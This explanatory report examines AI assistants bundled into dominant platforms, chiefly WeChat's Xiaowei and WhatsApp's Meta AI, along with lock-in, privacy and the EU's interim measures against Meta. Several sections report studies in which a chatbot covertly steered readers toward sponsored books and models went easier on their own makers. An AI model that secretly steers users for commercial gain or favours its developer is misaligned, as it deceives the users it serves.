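# AI assistants bundled into dominant platforms: exposure, exit and incentives for safety

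## What changes when an assistant comes with a platform people cannot easily leave

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. People use the best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, by going to its website or installing its app. Companies that already own a messaging app, a social network or an operating system can also find users by adding an assistant to a product people already have. Meta has put Meta AI into WhatsApp, Microsoft has put Copilot into Windows and Word, and Google has put Gemini into its apps for Android phones. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is part of the social network X. In China, Tencent has an assistant called Xiaowei for WeChat, an app that more than a billion people use to send messages, pay and reach outside services.

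Economists call this bundling, which means supplying one product as part of another. For example, a hotel bundles when it includes breakfast in the price of a room, so guests who never eat breakfast still pay for it.

Someone who installs ChatGPT chooses whether to have an assistant and which one, but when an assistant is bundled, the platform's owner makes both choices. In October 2026, Morgan's *How to remove AI from your life* quoted a member of the British consumer organisation Which? who had just bought a laptop, kept encountering AI and wanted none of it. Ellis (2026), in *I hate having Gemini in Google Messages*, described much the same experience on phones, where a Gemini button appears in Google's texting app without the user asking for it.

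A bundled assistant raises more concern than other bundled software, such as a phone's calculator, because it gives advice, may see private material, and in some versions acts for the user by sending messages, booking or buying. An assistant that acts for the user is usually called an agent. How much harm a bad assistant can do depends on how many people it reaches, how deeply it is involved in their affairs, whether they can refuse it, and how much its owner loses when something goes wrong.

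### Why people stay

A default is the option that applies when the user does nothing. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of how apps press AI features on people, gives several examples. Strava, an exercise-tracking app, added AI comments to people's activities and offered no way to turn them off. Snapchat lists its assistant among a user's contacts even if the user has never written to it. Defaults can be helpful, since many people would never find a useful feature otherwise, but anyone too busy to look through the settings ends up with whatever the default is.

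A dominant platform is a product that most people in a market use and that few can leave without losing contacts, services or data. For example, if the parents of a school class arrange everything in one messaging app, a parent who dislikes the app still has to use it. European law has a similar category, the "gatekeeper", which the European Commission describes as an important gateway between businesses and users, with an entrenched and durable position. One threshold for gatekeepers is 45 million monthly users, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* page. Ordinary competition law looks at market share instead, and the Commission's new guidelines treat dominance as generally unlikely below 40%, according to the law firm summary *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026). Neither figure measures how hard it is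 for a particular person to leave.

Two economic ideas explain most of that difficulty, and *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) defines both. A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. A switching cost is whatever a customer has to spend or redo to change supplier, such as closing one bank account and opening another. A determined person can overcome a switching cost alone, but overcoming a network effect requires other users to move as well.

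AI may change what keeps customers on a platform. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that software agents will soon do the tedious work of moving, such as copying data and testing the new set-up, so lock-in that consists only of this labour will disappear. Customers would still be held back by other people's refusal to move and by any history they cannot take with them. Assistants are very good at accumulating such history. Someone who has spent years telling one assistant about their habits and troubles has to start again with the next, and *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) treats this loss as partly psychological. That claim is so far theoretical, with no measurements to support it.

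### Two ways for an assistant to fail

Alignment is the degree to which an assistant acts as its users, and the other people it affects, would want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) identifies eight kinds of alignment failure, classified by who gains and who loses. Two matter most for bundled assistants. In the first, the technology malfunctions and harms the user without benefiting anyone, as when an assistant gives the wrong dose for a medicine. In the second, the assistant favours its developer at the user's expense, as when it steers a shopper towards whatever pays the developer most. The developer makes money from the second kind of failure but not the first, so its motives differ between the two.

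Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well a chatbot could steer people towards sponsored products. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than chance. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade, the figure rose to 61.2%. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning in advance reduced it only to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Fewer than one in four people facing the persuasive chatbot noticed any bias.

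The readers do not seem to have felt cheated. They were about as willing as the search group to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, and most who kept it stuck to that choice after learning of the trick. But a book is a low-stakes purchase, and the experimenters wrote the instructions, so the result shows only what a platform owner could do.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, came closer to measuring actual conduct. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and tested whether each company's models went easier on their own maker. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI did, with an effect about four times as large for xAI as for OpenAI. The researchers found no evidence of this for Alibaba, or for Meta and Google, which own some of the largest platforms in the world. Platform owners were therefore not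 consistently the worst offenders, although xAI's Grok, which comes with X, showed the most partiality. But Finke and Casper tested the models through a programming interface, not inside WhatsApp or Android, and they could not tell whether any company had intended the result.

A conflict of interest is also arguably a reason for concern before any harm appears. A lawyer who secretly works for the other side has such a conflict even if her advice is good. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to developers who profit from keeping users engaged. Correcting one bad behaviour improves the assistant's answers, but the company still profits from engagement, so it makes its next decision under the same conflict.

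### Exposure: people reached and access to their affairs

Counting a platform's users overstates exposure to its bundled assistant, at least for bad advice, because many people who have the assistant ignore it. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI. In the month before the survey, 20.5% of them had used Meta AI, but only 0.6% relied on it for most of their tasks. For Copilot, the figures were 35% and 4.1%. ChatGPT, which most people seek out, was the main assistant for 58%. Gemini is an exception, since Google builds it into many products and it was still the main assistant for a quarter of these users. A survey like this may also miss people who read an assistant's output without thinking of themselves as users.

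The other dimension is access. A search engine returns links and leaves the person to act on them, while an agent with the user's permission can read, compare, fill in forms and draft messages inside the user's account. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes this difference in detail. An assistant that a hundred million people ask about the weather has wide reach but hardly any access, while one that manages the email and bank accounts of ten thousand people has far more access but fewer users. Bundling makes it easier to have both reach and access, because the platform often already holds users' messages, contacts and payment details.

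### Exit and voice

A user can get away from a bundled assistant at three levels, each harder than the one before.

The mildest form of exit is to switch the assistant off. On Windows 11, users can uninstall the Copilot app like any other. In Microsoft's office programs, Morgan explains, they have to turn Copilot off separately in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and do so again on any other computer. 9to5Mac reported that WhatsApp called its AI feature "entirely optional" although users could not remove its button from the app. The phrase is defensible in that nobody has to type anything to Meta AI.

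People who stay on a platform may still be able to use a rival's assistant there, but only if the platform's owner permits it. Microsoft (2025) announced that Copilot would leave WhatsApp on January 15, 2026 because WhatsApp had changed its policies, part of a dispute that drew in competition authorities. Users could not carry their chat history over to Microsoft's own apps. Many platforms have a fairly plain commercial motive for keeping outsiders away, because they sell their users' attention to advertisers. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) points out that an outside agent can fetch what the user wants without the user seeing any advertisements. Even when a platform admits rivals, switching assistants may leave the user with the same errors if they run on the same underlying model. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026)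 extends the point to shared computing infrastructure.

The last resort is to leave the platform. A WhatsApp user who strongly dislikes Meta AI can install another messaging app in a minute, but then has to persuade the people they message to switch too.

These changes don't apply to assistants that people choose for themselves. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 388 active users, 82.4% used two or more assistants. That is a healthy sign for competition among assistants, but it doesn't mean people can leave a bundled one, since a person who starts using ChatGPT still has Meta AI in WhatsApp.

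In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways in which customers or members respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit), which managers see as falling sales, or they can stay and protest to the managers or anyone else who will listen (voice). Voice usually takes more effort than exit. Hirschman later wrote that people normally feel it as "a chore and a cost", though in some situations they come to value protest for its own sake.

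Some users have voiced their dislike of Gemini in Google Messages in a way that takes very little effort, by voting in a poll. Oberoi (2026), in *Your least favorite Google Messages feature was a clear favorite*, reported that nearly half of the 1,144 votes named Gemini as the least-liked feature. The voters were readers of a technology site who chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence about Android users in general. Complaining has not obviously worked, since Ellis notes that Google kept adding Gemini to more of its services while people objected.

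However, Hirschman did not think that easy exit always helps. When the parents who care most about schooling move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their most persistent critics, and officials may welcome the drop in complaints. By that reasoning, a platform nobody can leave might have the loudest and best-informed critics. The owner may still not act on their complaints, and Hirschman gave no formula for predicting whether it will.

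### What the owner stands to lose

Making an assistant safer takes money and staff time and causes delays. An owner recoups some of this if harm would otherwise drive away users or advertisers, lead to lawsuits or lose it the goodwill of governments. Two hypotheses about bundling share this premise but lead to opposite conclusions.

One argument is that captive users weaken the pressure for safety. If an assistant that people chose for themselves behaves badly, its maker can lose its customers within days. The owner of a dominant platform keeps most of them, so each dollar it spends on preventing harm saves it less revenue. Klemperer makes a similar point about quality: if everyone expects a firm to be able to win back any customers it loses, they all keep choosing that firm, and it may never offer the high quality it is capable of. He also describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which firms with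 many locked-in customers charge more because they gain more from existing customers than from new ones. An owner that charges nothing for its assistant could instead take advantage of locked-in users by putting more advertising in the answers or testing less before release. Applying Klemperer's work to safety is only an analogy, since he was writing about prices and quality and did not consider safety. He also found little convincing empirical evidence on whether switching costs raise profits. Economists have since built models that address safety directly and have reached different conclusions.

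The rival hypothesis is that a large, visible owner has stronger reasons to make its assistant safe and is better able to do so. A start-up whose assistant causes a scandal can lose the assistant, but Meta or Tencent could also damage its messaging and advertising businesses and its relations with regulators. Much of the cost of safety work is the same for a thousand users as for a billion, so a large company can afford more of it. It can also fix a fault for all its users with one update, whereas fixing the same fault in fifty small products would require fifty companies to act.

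Competition also has dangers. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) describes how the race for market share gives AI companies reasons to under-evaluate risks and release models early. An owner with secure users should have less need to hurry, but owners may not feel secure yet. Firms compete hardest before customers are locked in, and Farrell and Klemperer note in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that this competition can be fiercer than the ordinary kind. Meta has captive users for messaging, but on Zou's figures hardly any Americans rely on its assistant, so it may be competing as hard as any other company.

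Each hypothesis could be right about a different kind of fault. The owner of an assistant gains nothing by leaving a visible error in place, and the owner's size makes the repair quicker. Steering that makes the owner money is a harder case, because the owner has a reason to keep it and users may never find out. Most of the people whom Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered towards sponsored books did not notice, so they had no reason to leave or complain.

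## WeChat's Xiaowei: an assistant inside a super app

WeChat began as a messaging app. Tencent has since added a payment service, a feed of friends' posts called Moments, a video section called Channels, and mini programs, which are small services from other companies that run inside WeChat without separate installation. An app that combines this many services is usually called a super app. *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes people in China messaging, paying, booking, shopping and calling taxis without leaving WeChat. Patients can also use mini programs to register at hospitals.

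WeChat had 1.45 billion monthly active accounts in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). The figure includes the international version and counts accounts rather than people, but those accounts still cover most of China's adults.

Some of what WeChat does is easy to replace. Alipay, a rival payment app, works in most Chinese shops, and large restaurant chains have their own apps. Messaging is much harder to replace, because a user's relatives, colleagues and landlord would have to switch too. Businesses also have a reason to build mini programs where their customers are, and each new mini program, such as a café's, gives customers another reason to keep WeChat. A user who merely dislikes WeChat's assistant is therefore unlikely to leave.

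### From a limited test to 30 million daily users

Tencent began testing Xiaowei with a small group of users on June 20, 2026. According to Stanciuc, the company was aiming for a public launch in the third quarter.

The launch has been slower than that. By mid-September Tencent had extended the test to WeChat on computers, where Xiaowei could also help find and handle files and web pages. On November 18 Tencent published its first user figure, 30 million people a day, and its head of public relations, Zhang Jun, said the test was still widening. Users can now find Xiaowei in more than 30 places within WeChat, including Moments and Channels.

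The Chinese blogger 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, divided Xiaowei's 30 million daily users by WeChat's monthly accounts and got about 2%. This low figure is weak evidence of how much people like Xiaowei, because it compares daily users with monthly accounts, many of which did not have the assistant yet. Without knowing how many did, nobody outside Tencent can work out what share of people offered Xiaowei use it.

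The absolute number of users matters more for exposure. If Xiaowei made a harmful mistake for one in every thousand of its daily users, it would harm 30,000 people a day while still in testing.

### How Xiaowei orders a drink

In the June test, a user opened Xiaowei by tapping its icon at the top left of WeChat's main screen or by swiping right, then typed or spoke a request. The news site 界面新闻 tried it and reported in *AI助手小微偷看用户隐私？* (2026) that it could send a birthday message to someone's mother, start a money transfer to a contact, pick out the highlights of two days of Moments posts, and remind the user to drink water in five minutes.

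Xiaowei could also buy things. A user could ask for a drink from HeyTea, a Chinese tea chain, and specify the sugar and ice. Xiaowei then placed the order through the mini program of either HeyTea or Meituan, a delivery company, depending on which the user picked. The user only had to confirm the payment by hand. Users could book hotels and taxis the same way.

Most of Xiaowei's answers come from WeLM, a language model built by WeChat's team. Some come from DeepSeek, a Chinese family of models that anyone can download and run. Tencent decides which model handles each request.

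WeChat explains to developers what happens behind such an order in 微信's *运行机制*, a technical guide whose title means "operating mechanism". Its example is a latte with little sugar from an imaginary shop called WeStore:

1. The user asks for the latte. WeChat's servers load the shop's "skill", a package in which the shop's developers have set out what their service can do.
2. A language model interprets the request and picks a function from the skill, in this case one that creates an order.
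3. The WeChat app runs the shop's code for that function. The code identifies the user and places the order with the shop's own computers.
4. The model tells the app to display the order as a card. The user looks at it and taps a button to confirm payment.
5. The model picks a second function, for payment. The shop prepares the bill and the app opens WeChat Pay.
6. The app checks whether the payment went through and shows the result on another card.

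The card in step 4 is the user's main protection. If the model mishears "small" as "large", the user can see the mistake before paying, provided they read the card before tapping the button. The card is much less useful against steering, because the order on it would still be correct if an assistant picked a café because the café had paid to be picked.

WeChat has since tightened step 5. On July 3, according to 微信's *更新日志* (2026), its change log for developers, it stopped allowing payment functions inside the code that the model calls. Payment now has to start from a card or from a page of the shop's mini program, both of which the user can see. WeChat put the same restriction on making phone calls, choosing a delivery address, opening the user's settings and several other functions. WeChat doesn't explain the change in the log, and the reason may have been partly technical, but the change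 came only two weeks after the test began and reduces the ways the model can spend a user's money by mistake.

Tencent also introduced a WeChat Pay card for AI on June 17 to make payment easier for agents. According to 长安街知事's *微信AI助手上线？* (2026), the card lets an agent handle a purchase from recommendation to payment within one conversation. The description doesn't specify whether the user has to approve each purchase. If approval isn't required, the card would remove the check that caught the wrong size of latte.

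### How shops connect, and who may pay

Xiaowei can order from a shop in this way only if the shop's developers write a skill. Tencent tries to make that easy. 腾讯云开发's *用微信云开发,将你的小程序快速接入微信 AI 生态* (2026) offers templates, including one for drinks that covers everything from searching the menu to entering an address and paying.

A shop can connect to Xiaowei by letting customers complete the order on cards inside the conversation, or by having Xiaowei send them to a page of the shop's mini program, an option WeChat added in July. Cards are quicker for the customer, but the page gives the shop back some control over what customers see, such as its full menu and special offers.

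If a shop hasn't written a skill, the model has nothing to call. Customers can still open the shop's mini program by hand, but someone who asks Xiaowei for "a coffee nearby" may never hear of the shop. If many customers start ordering by asking, shops will have little choice but to write skills.

Tencent hopes to earn money from Xiaowei. On the November earnings call, its president, Martin Lau, mentioned a fee that merchants and service providers would pay for matching their agents with users' agents. 卫夕指北 interprets the fee as a commission on orders that Xiaowei sends to mini programs. Lau said that WeChat as a whole brings in hundreds of billions of yuan a year and that an extra 10% or 20% would be very considerable. He said the effect should be clear within six to twelve months.

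Marketplaces normally charge commissions, and a commission could even help users, since Tencent would earn nothing from orders that nobody wants. But if merchants pay different rates, Tencent would gain by having Xiaowei recommend the ones that pay more. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that such steering could work very well and that few users would notice. There is no evidence that Xiaowei does this. It would also have little opportunity to steer a user who asks for HeyTea by name, so the risk is greater with vaguer requests.

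### What users can switch off

On June 20 Tencent's customer service told 长安街知事 that Xiaowei was a built-in function and that users could not switch it off for now. This affected few people at the time, since only those in the test had the icon.

By September users could switch off Xiaowei's memory, the information it keeps about them for later conversations. Customer service told 界面新闻 that users can find the setting by opening Xiaowei, tapping the three dots at the top right, and going through "Settings" and "Memory and privacy" to "Memory". This control is useful, but it doesn't turn off Xiaowei itself, and the assistant's icon and other entry points remain.

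Users can switch off the memory. The last clear answer on whether they can switch off the assistant itself dates from June, and it is uncertain whether Tencent has added a switch since. People who don't want Xiaowei can ignore it, but that takes more effort when it appears in 30 places instead of one.

How much the lack of an off switch matters depends on what Xiaowei does when nobody is using it. In September, posts on Chinese social media accused Xiaowei of reading people's chat records directly and spying on everything private in WeChat. On September 15, a WeChat employee who posts under the name Kecun Xiaojiang replied that these claims were false. He said that Xiaowei reads a chat only when the user is in that chat and chooses "Ask Xiaowei". He said it then takes the messages the user has specified from the WeChat app on the device, analyses them, and does not keep the originals. Customer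 service added that Tencent does not use the messages for training.

The employee also said more generally that Xiaowei can never see more than the user can, which would prevent it from retrieving a friend's deleted Moments posts. This limit is rather weak, because users can see years of their own private conversations. The rule that Xiaowei reads chats only on request protects users far better, if Tencent keeps to it.

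According to the employee, Xiaowei suggests questions without being asked, based on the accounts a user follows and what they have browsed in Channels and elsewhere. Xiaowei fetches messages from the user's device but does not necessarily process them there. Lau said in November that some of the computing could move to phones in future, which implies that much of it now happens on Tencent's servers. Users cannot verify what those servers keep.

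Xiaowei also affects the other person in the chat. If Anna asks Xiaowei to summarise her conversation with Ben, it reads Ben's messages too. Ben may have switched off Xiaowei's memory on his own phone, or may not have Xiaowei at all. WeChat's reply mentioned only the consent of the person who asks.

The same month, WeChat was testing a feature that would involve other people more directly. TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature that lets two assistants talk* (2026) describes how one user's Xiaowei can contact a friend's Xiaowei to arrange a meal or coordinate schedules. The friend must agree before the two assistants talk. The assistants then report back to their users and ask them to make the important decisions. When 界面新闻 tried it, the exchange appeared only inside Xiaowei, not in the friends' ordinary chat.

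This could save people a lot of messages about who is free on Thursday. But each assistant has to decide how much to reveal about its user. Someone who wants to avoid a dinner might not want their assistant to mention that their calendar is empty. If Xiaowei handles this badly, it embarrasses a person in front of a friend. The friend's assistant has the same maker, so it may well make the same mistake. WeChat had not announced when or how widely it would release the feature.

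### A small model for everyone

Lau explained on the November call why Xiaowei is less capable than some other agents. 钛媒体's *腾讯刘炽平谈“小微”* (2026) reports him saying that many agents are open only to a small number of paying users, whereas Xiaowei is meant for everyone on WeChat. To keep costs down, Tencent uses a small model. Lau expected that Xiaowei, even with all 1.4 billion users, would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao, Tencent's separate chatbot app, had cost early in the year.

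A UBS analyst compared Xiaowei with Muse, Meta's new agent. Lau agreed that Xiaowei was weaker but said this was deliberate. He wants everyone to have an adequate assistant first, and expects Xiaowei to become as powerful as Muse within a year or 18 months as computing gets more efficient.

A large company can spread the cost of one-time safety work, such as testing a model before release, over many users. Lau's reasoning complicates this argument for bundling, because other precautions cost money every time someone uses the assistant. Examples include using a larger model that understands requests better, or a second model that checks each action before it happens. An owner that offers its assistant to more than a billion people, most of whom pay nothing for it, has a strong reason to keep the cost of each request low.

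Tencent may have made Xiaowei safer by holding back its abilities, even if Lau's stated reason was cost. Small models generally misunderstand more than large ones, but an assistant that can do less also has fewer ways to cause serious damage, so it would be wrong to conclude that Tencent is skimping on safety. The blogger 卫夕指北 suspects that caution also played a part, because WeChat holds so much of people's information that its team has to be careful. The blogger had already noticed in August that Xiaowei's abilities were being held back (卫夕指北, 2026, *WorkBuddy存在感极强*).

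Tencent can afford to spend more. 卫夕指北 calculated from Tencent's accounts that its new AI products reduced operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter, though most of that was research and Xiaowei was only one of several products. In August, 时代财经's *腾讯“赛马”走到大模型十字路口* (2026) reported that WeChat's AI team was hiring on a large scale for every stage of model building, including evaluation. Evaluators may look for dangerous behaviour, but they also check whether a model writes good Chinese or understands a coffee order, so the hiring doesn't show how much Tencent spends on safety. Figures for that spending, or an example of Tencent delaying a feature because it was unsafe, would be much better evidence on whether having captive users leads the company to spend more or less on safety.

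If Xiaowei matches Muse by 2028, as Lau's timetable has it, it will have much more power to act and may be available to everyone on WeChat. Tencent could use the time before then to find faults while the assistant is weak and they would do less harm.

### Where Tencent's hold is weaker

Owning WeChat has not made every Tencent assistant popular. Lau said on the same call that Yuanbao had been less successful than Tencent expected, and TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026) reports that the company had cut spending on it substantially. Tencent now concentrates on making Yuanbao more capable instead of gaining users.

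Yuanbao is a separate app that people had to choose to use, and too few did, despite the money spent on it. Tencent responded by improving the product, which is how market pressure is supposed to work. But because Yuanbao wasn't bundled, its troubles are better evidence about promotion than about bundling. They may even have made bundling more attractive to Tencent, since it doesn't have to persuade anyone to install an assistant inside WeChat.

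Rival assistants could also discipline Xiaowei if they could work inside WeChat. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of a phone assistant based on its chatbot Doubao on a ZTE handset. The assistant could look at the screen and tap through other apps as a person would, so it didn't need those apps to offer a connection. Some users soon reported that WeChat was logging them out or blocking them. WeChat said it had done nothing special and that its existing security controls had probably been triggered. Within days ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat.

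WeChat's explanation is plausible. Software that taps through an app that holds messages and money looks a lot like fraud, and a platform that ignored it would be careless. Tencent also had a commercial reason to keep a competitor's agent out, and the same security controls served both purposes. It's very hard for outsiders to tell whether security or competition mattered more.

A smaller incident raises a similar doubt. According to gmt8press' *Thousand Questions Toolbox mini program is restricted by WeChat* (2026), in February 2026 WeChat put a warning on a mini program from Alibaba, another of its main rivals in AI. The warning said that many users had complained and that the program might involve fraud, and its main button was "Stop Access". Anyone who continued had to scroll through advice about fraudulent health courses. Few users will click past a warning like that, though the complaints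 may have been real, and one short news item is thin evidence.

In June 2026 WeChat became more open to outside assistants. Chang (2026) reported in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* that WeChat was working with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo to let their phones' built-in assistants send WeChat messages and start voice and video calls. Honor had already introduced the feature on some phones through its assistant, Yoyo. Apple's Siri could already send WeChat messages, but Tencent had generally denied outside assistants deep access to the app.

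The change gives users an alternative for two common tasks, and it shows that Tencent will allow other companies' assistants into WeChat when it sees an advantage. Phone makers have some bargaining power because WeChat runs on their devices. However, unlike ByteDance's assistant, theirs can use only the commands that WeChat has agreed to accept. The owner of an Honor phone can ask Yoyo to tell a friend that they are running late, but based on the features announced in June, they would still need to use Xiaowei or order by hand to get a latte from a mini program.

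## WhatsApp and the exclusion of rival assistants

Tencent generally kept outside assistants out of WeChat until its agreement with the phone makers. Meta, which owns the messaging app WhatsApp, instead let rival assistants in for more than two years and then shut them out, and competition authorities in Italy, Brazil and the European Union intervened. WhatsApp reports three billion users, about twice the number of WeChat accounts.

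### Where Meta AI appears

Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, appears in several parts of WhatsApp. The search box for old messages also includes a prompt to ask Meta AI. In any chat, someone can type "@Meta AI" and a question, and the others see the exchange. WhatsApp's product page also advertises help with writing, tools for making and editing pictures, and summaries of unread messages. These features are limited compared with Muse, Meta's newer agent, which can act in a user's private accounts.

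Meta AI is becoming more prominent in WhatsApp. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026), a test version from early November lets users keep several conversations with Meta AI in their main chat list. Users can give each one a name and a picture, so it looks much like a chat with another contact.

WhatsApp describes itself as one of the most popular ways to use AI in the world, but gives no figure. Zou's survey found that hardly any Americans rely mainly on Meta AI, but it did not cover countries where almost everyone uses WhatsApp. If 1% of WhatsApp's users consulted the assistant, that would be 30 million people.

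### What Meta AI can read

WhatsApp protects personal chats with end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message before it leaves, and only the devices of people in the chat can unscramble it, so neither WhatsApp nor Meta receives a readable copy. WeChat users, by contrast, have to trust Tencent's statement that Xiaowei reads chats only on request.

The protection ends when someone writes to the assistant, because Meta receives whatever that person sends it. Factly, an Indian fact-checking site, checked WhatsApp's help pages and found that Meta can access messages that mention @Meta AI or that users deliberately share with it, but not the rest of a group chat or the members' contact details.

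As with Xiaowei, another person in the chat can bring in Meta AI. The EFF, an American digital rights group, gives the example of a friend who types @Meta AI in a shared chat and asks a question. That part of the conversation is not end-to-end encrypted, and Meta may use it to train AI.

Summaries of unread messages are harder to square with encryption, because the assistant has to process private messages to write them. WhatsApp's solution is a system called Private Processing. heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats* describes how it works:

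1. The phone contacts Meta's servers through relays run by other companies, which hide who is asking.
2. The phone and the server agree on a temporary key that Meta and WhatsApp don't have.
3. The messages go to a sealed area of the server, where the AI writes the summary and sends it back.

If the system works as described, Meta can summarize messages without being able to read them. But the system protects only privacy, and the summary can still be wrong. It might, for example, give the time of a dinner as seven when the group agreed on eight.

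Users can choose to link WhatsApp to their Facebook or Instagram accounts, which also lets Meta personalise Meta AI with information from those apps. An outside assistant would not get the same information.

### What users can hide or remove

Users cannot switch off Meta AI in WhatsApp. WhatsApp (2026) said so in a March video caption, adding that the assistant's chat stays visible even to people who never use it. This was still the case on November 26, when Medina (2026), in *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp*, explained to Spanish-speaking readers that they could delete their conversations with Meta AI and the information they had given it, but could not remove the assistant.

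WhatsApp offers a partial block. A setting called Advanced Chat Privacy stops people in a chat from using Meta AI in that chat. It is off by default, users have to turn it on separately for each chat, and it doesn't remove the Meta AI button from the search box.

On September 30, WhatsApp extended its parental controls to teenagers' accounts and added restrictions on Meta AI, according to *WhatsApp expands parental controls to teen accounts* (Mendes, 2026). WhatsApp can therefore limit the assistant for particular accounts and chats. This suggests that the company gives adults no off switch for business reasons, not technical ones.

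In September some users on Reddit said @Meta AI had stopped responding in their groups. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) found no confirmation from WhatsApp, and the cause may have been a fault or a test.

### How Meta shut out its rivals

Companies use the WhatsApp for Business API to connect their own computers to WhatsApp, so that an airline, for example, can answer a passenger's question about luggage. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, and makers of AI assistants soon saw they could use it too. Users could then message an assistant in WhatsApp without installing anything else.

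Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, takes the following dates from the European Commission's full decision. Luzia, a smaller assistant, became available on WhatsApp in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta charged nothing for the replies these assistants sent to users. OpenAI counted 50 million people using ChatGPT on WhatsApp, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*.

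On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar general-purpose assistants from the interface. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from January 15, 2026 to those already using it. Airlines and shops could still use the interface to serve customers. From January, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp in most of Europe.

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation on December 4. On February 9 it sent Meta formal objections and said it intended to intervene before the investigation ended. On March 4 Meta replaced the ban with a fee of between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country.

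The fee adds up because conversations with an assistant involve many messages. At ten replies a day, a provider would owe Meta roughly €15 to €40 a month per user. The Commission objected in April that the fee amounted to another ban. Meta then offered free access for one month from May 13 while the two sides discussed a settlement.

They did not reach one in time. On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before October 15. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

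Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal does not suspend such an order unless the court says so. It is unclear how fully Meta has complied. Shortly after the deadline, the law firm Steptoe noted in *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* that nobody had publicly confirmed whether access was back. The Commission published the full decision on October 20, but the decision dates from June, so it can't show whether Meta complied.

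### Why the Commission acted before finishing its investigation

The Commission's order is an interim measure, a temporary instruction that applies while an investigation continues. To impose one, the Commission has to show that the company appears at first sight to have broken competition law, and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. The measure must also be proportionate. These conditions are demanding, and the Commission rarely attempts interim measures.

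Before its order against Meta, the European Commission had imposed interim measures only once under the current rules, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) mistakenly dates the Broadcom order to 2009. The EU's competition commissioner gave the correct year the same day in Ribera (2026), *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, as does the law firm Hausfeld in *Reaching tipping point*.

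The usual alternative is slow. Kirkwood cites a study for the Commission in which investigations of this kind took almost four years on average. The Commission began looking into Google's shopping service in 2010, reached a decision in 2017 and won the last appeal in 2024. An AI start-up that lost its main route to customers would probably not survive that long.

#### Dominance

The Commission found that Meta has been dominant in consumer messaging apps across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. Steptoe explains that the finding rests on WhatsApp's large number of users and on its network effects, which also make it hard for new messaging apps to get started.

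#### Refusing access

EU law allows a company to be dominant but not to abuse its dominance. Even dominant companies can normally choose whom they deal with. Since the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, a rival demanding access to a dominant company's infrastructure has had to show, among other things, that the infrastructure is indispensable. Makers of rival assistants would struggle to show this about WhatsApp, because most also offer their assistants through apps and websites.

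The Commission avoided that requirement by relying on a February 2025 judgment about Android Auto, Google's software for car screens. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held that access does not have to be indispensable when a company has developed the infrastructure for others to use. Meta had built the business interface for other companies and had let assistants use it, so the Commission applied the easier test. It treated the October ban as an outright refusal of access and the March fee as equivalent to one.

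The Commission's legal approach is new. Schrepel analysed 676 Commission decisions and found that only the WhatsApp decision cites the Android Auto judgment. In earlier cases in which a dominant company cut off an existing customer, the Commission and the courts considered that history but still applied the older line of cases. Steptoe, writing before the full text of the decision came out, expected the final outcome to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable, and the General Court may still rule that indispensability is the right test.

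Another objection was that companies will invest less if they have to share what they build. The Commission answered that Meta had already decided to invest and to grant access. That is reasonable for WhatsApp's existing interface, but other platform owners may respond by keeping their interfaces closed from the start, because *Bronner* still protects a company that builds something only for itself. If so, users may have less choice on future platforms, even though the decision gives them more on WhatsApp.

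#### Harm that would be hard to undo

The Commission argued that the market for assistants is still young enough for small companies to challenge large ones. Ribera warned that it could "tip" during a long investigation, with one company getting too far ahead for others to catch up. Steptoe adds that early access to WhatsApp may determine which assistants gain users and data. A fine on Meta years later would not help a start-up that had already closed.

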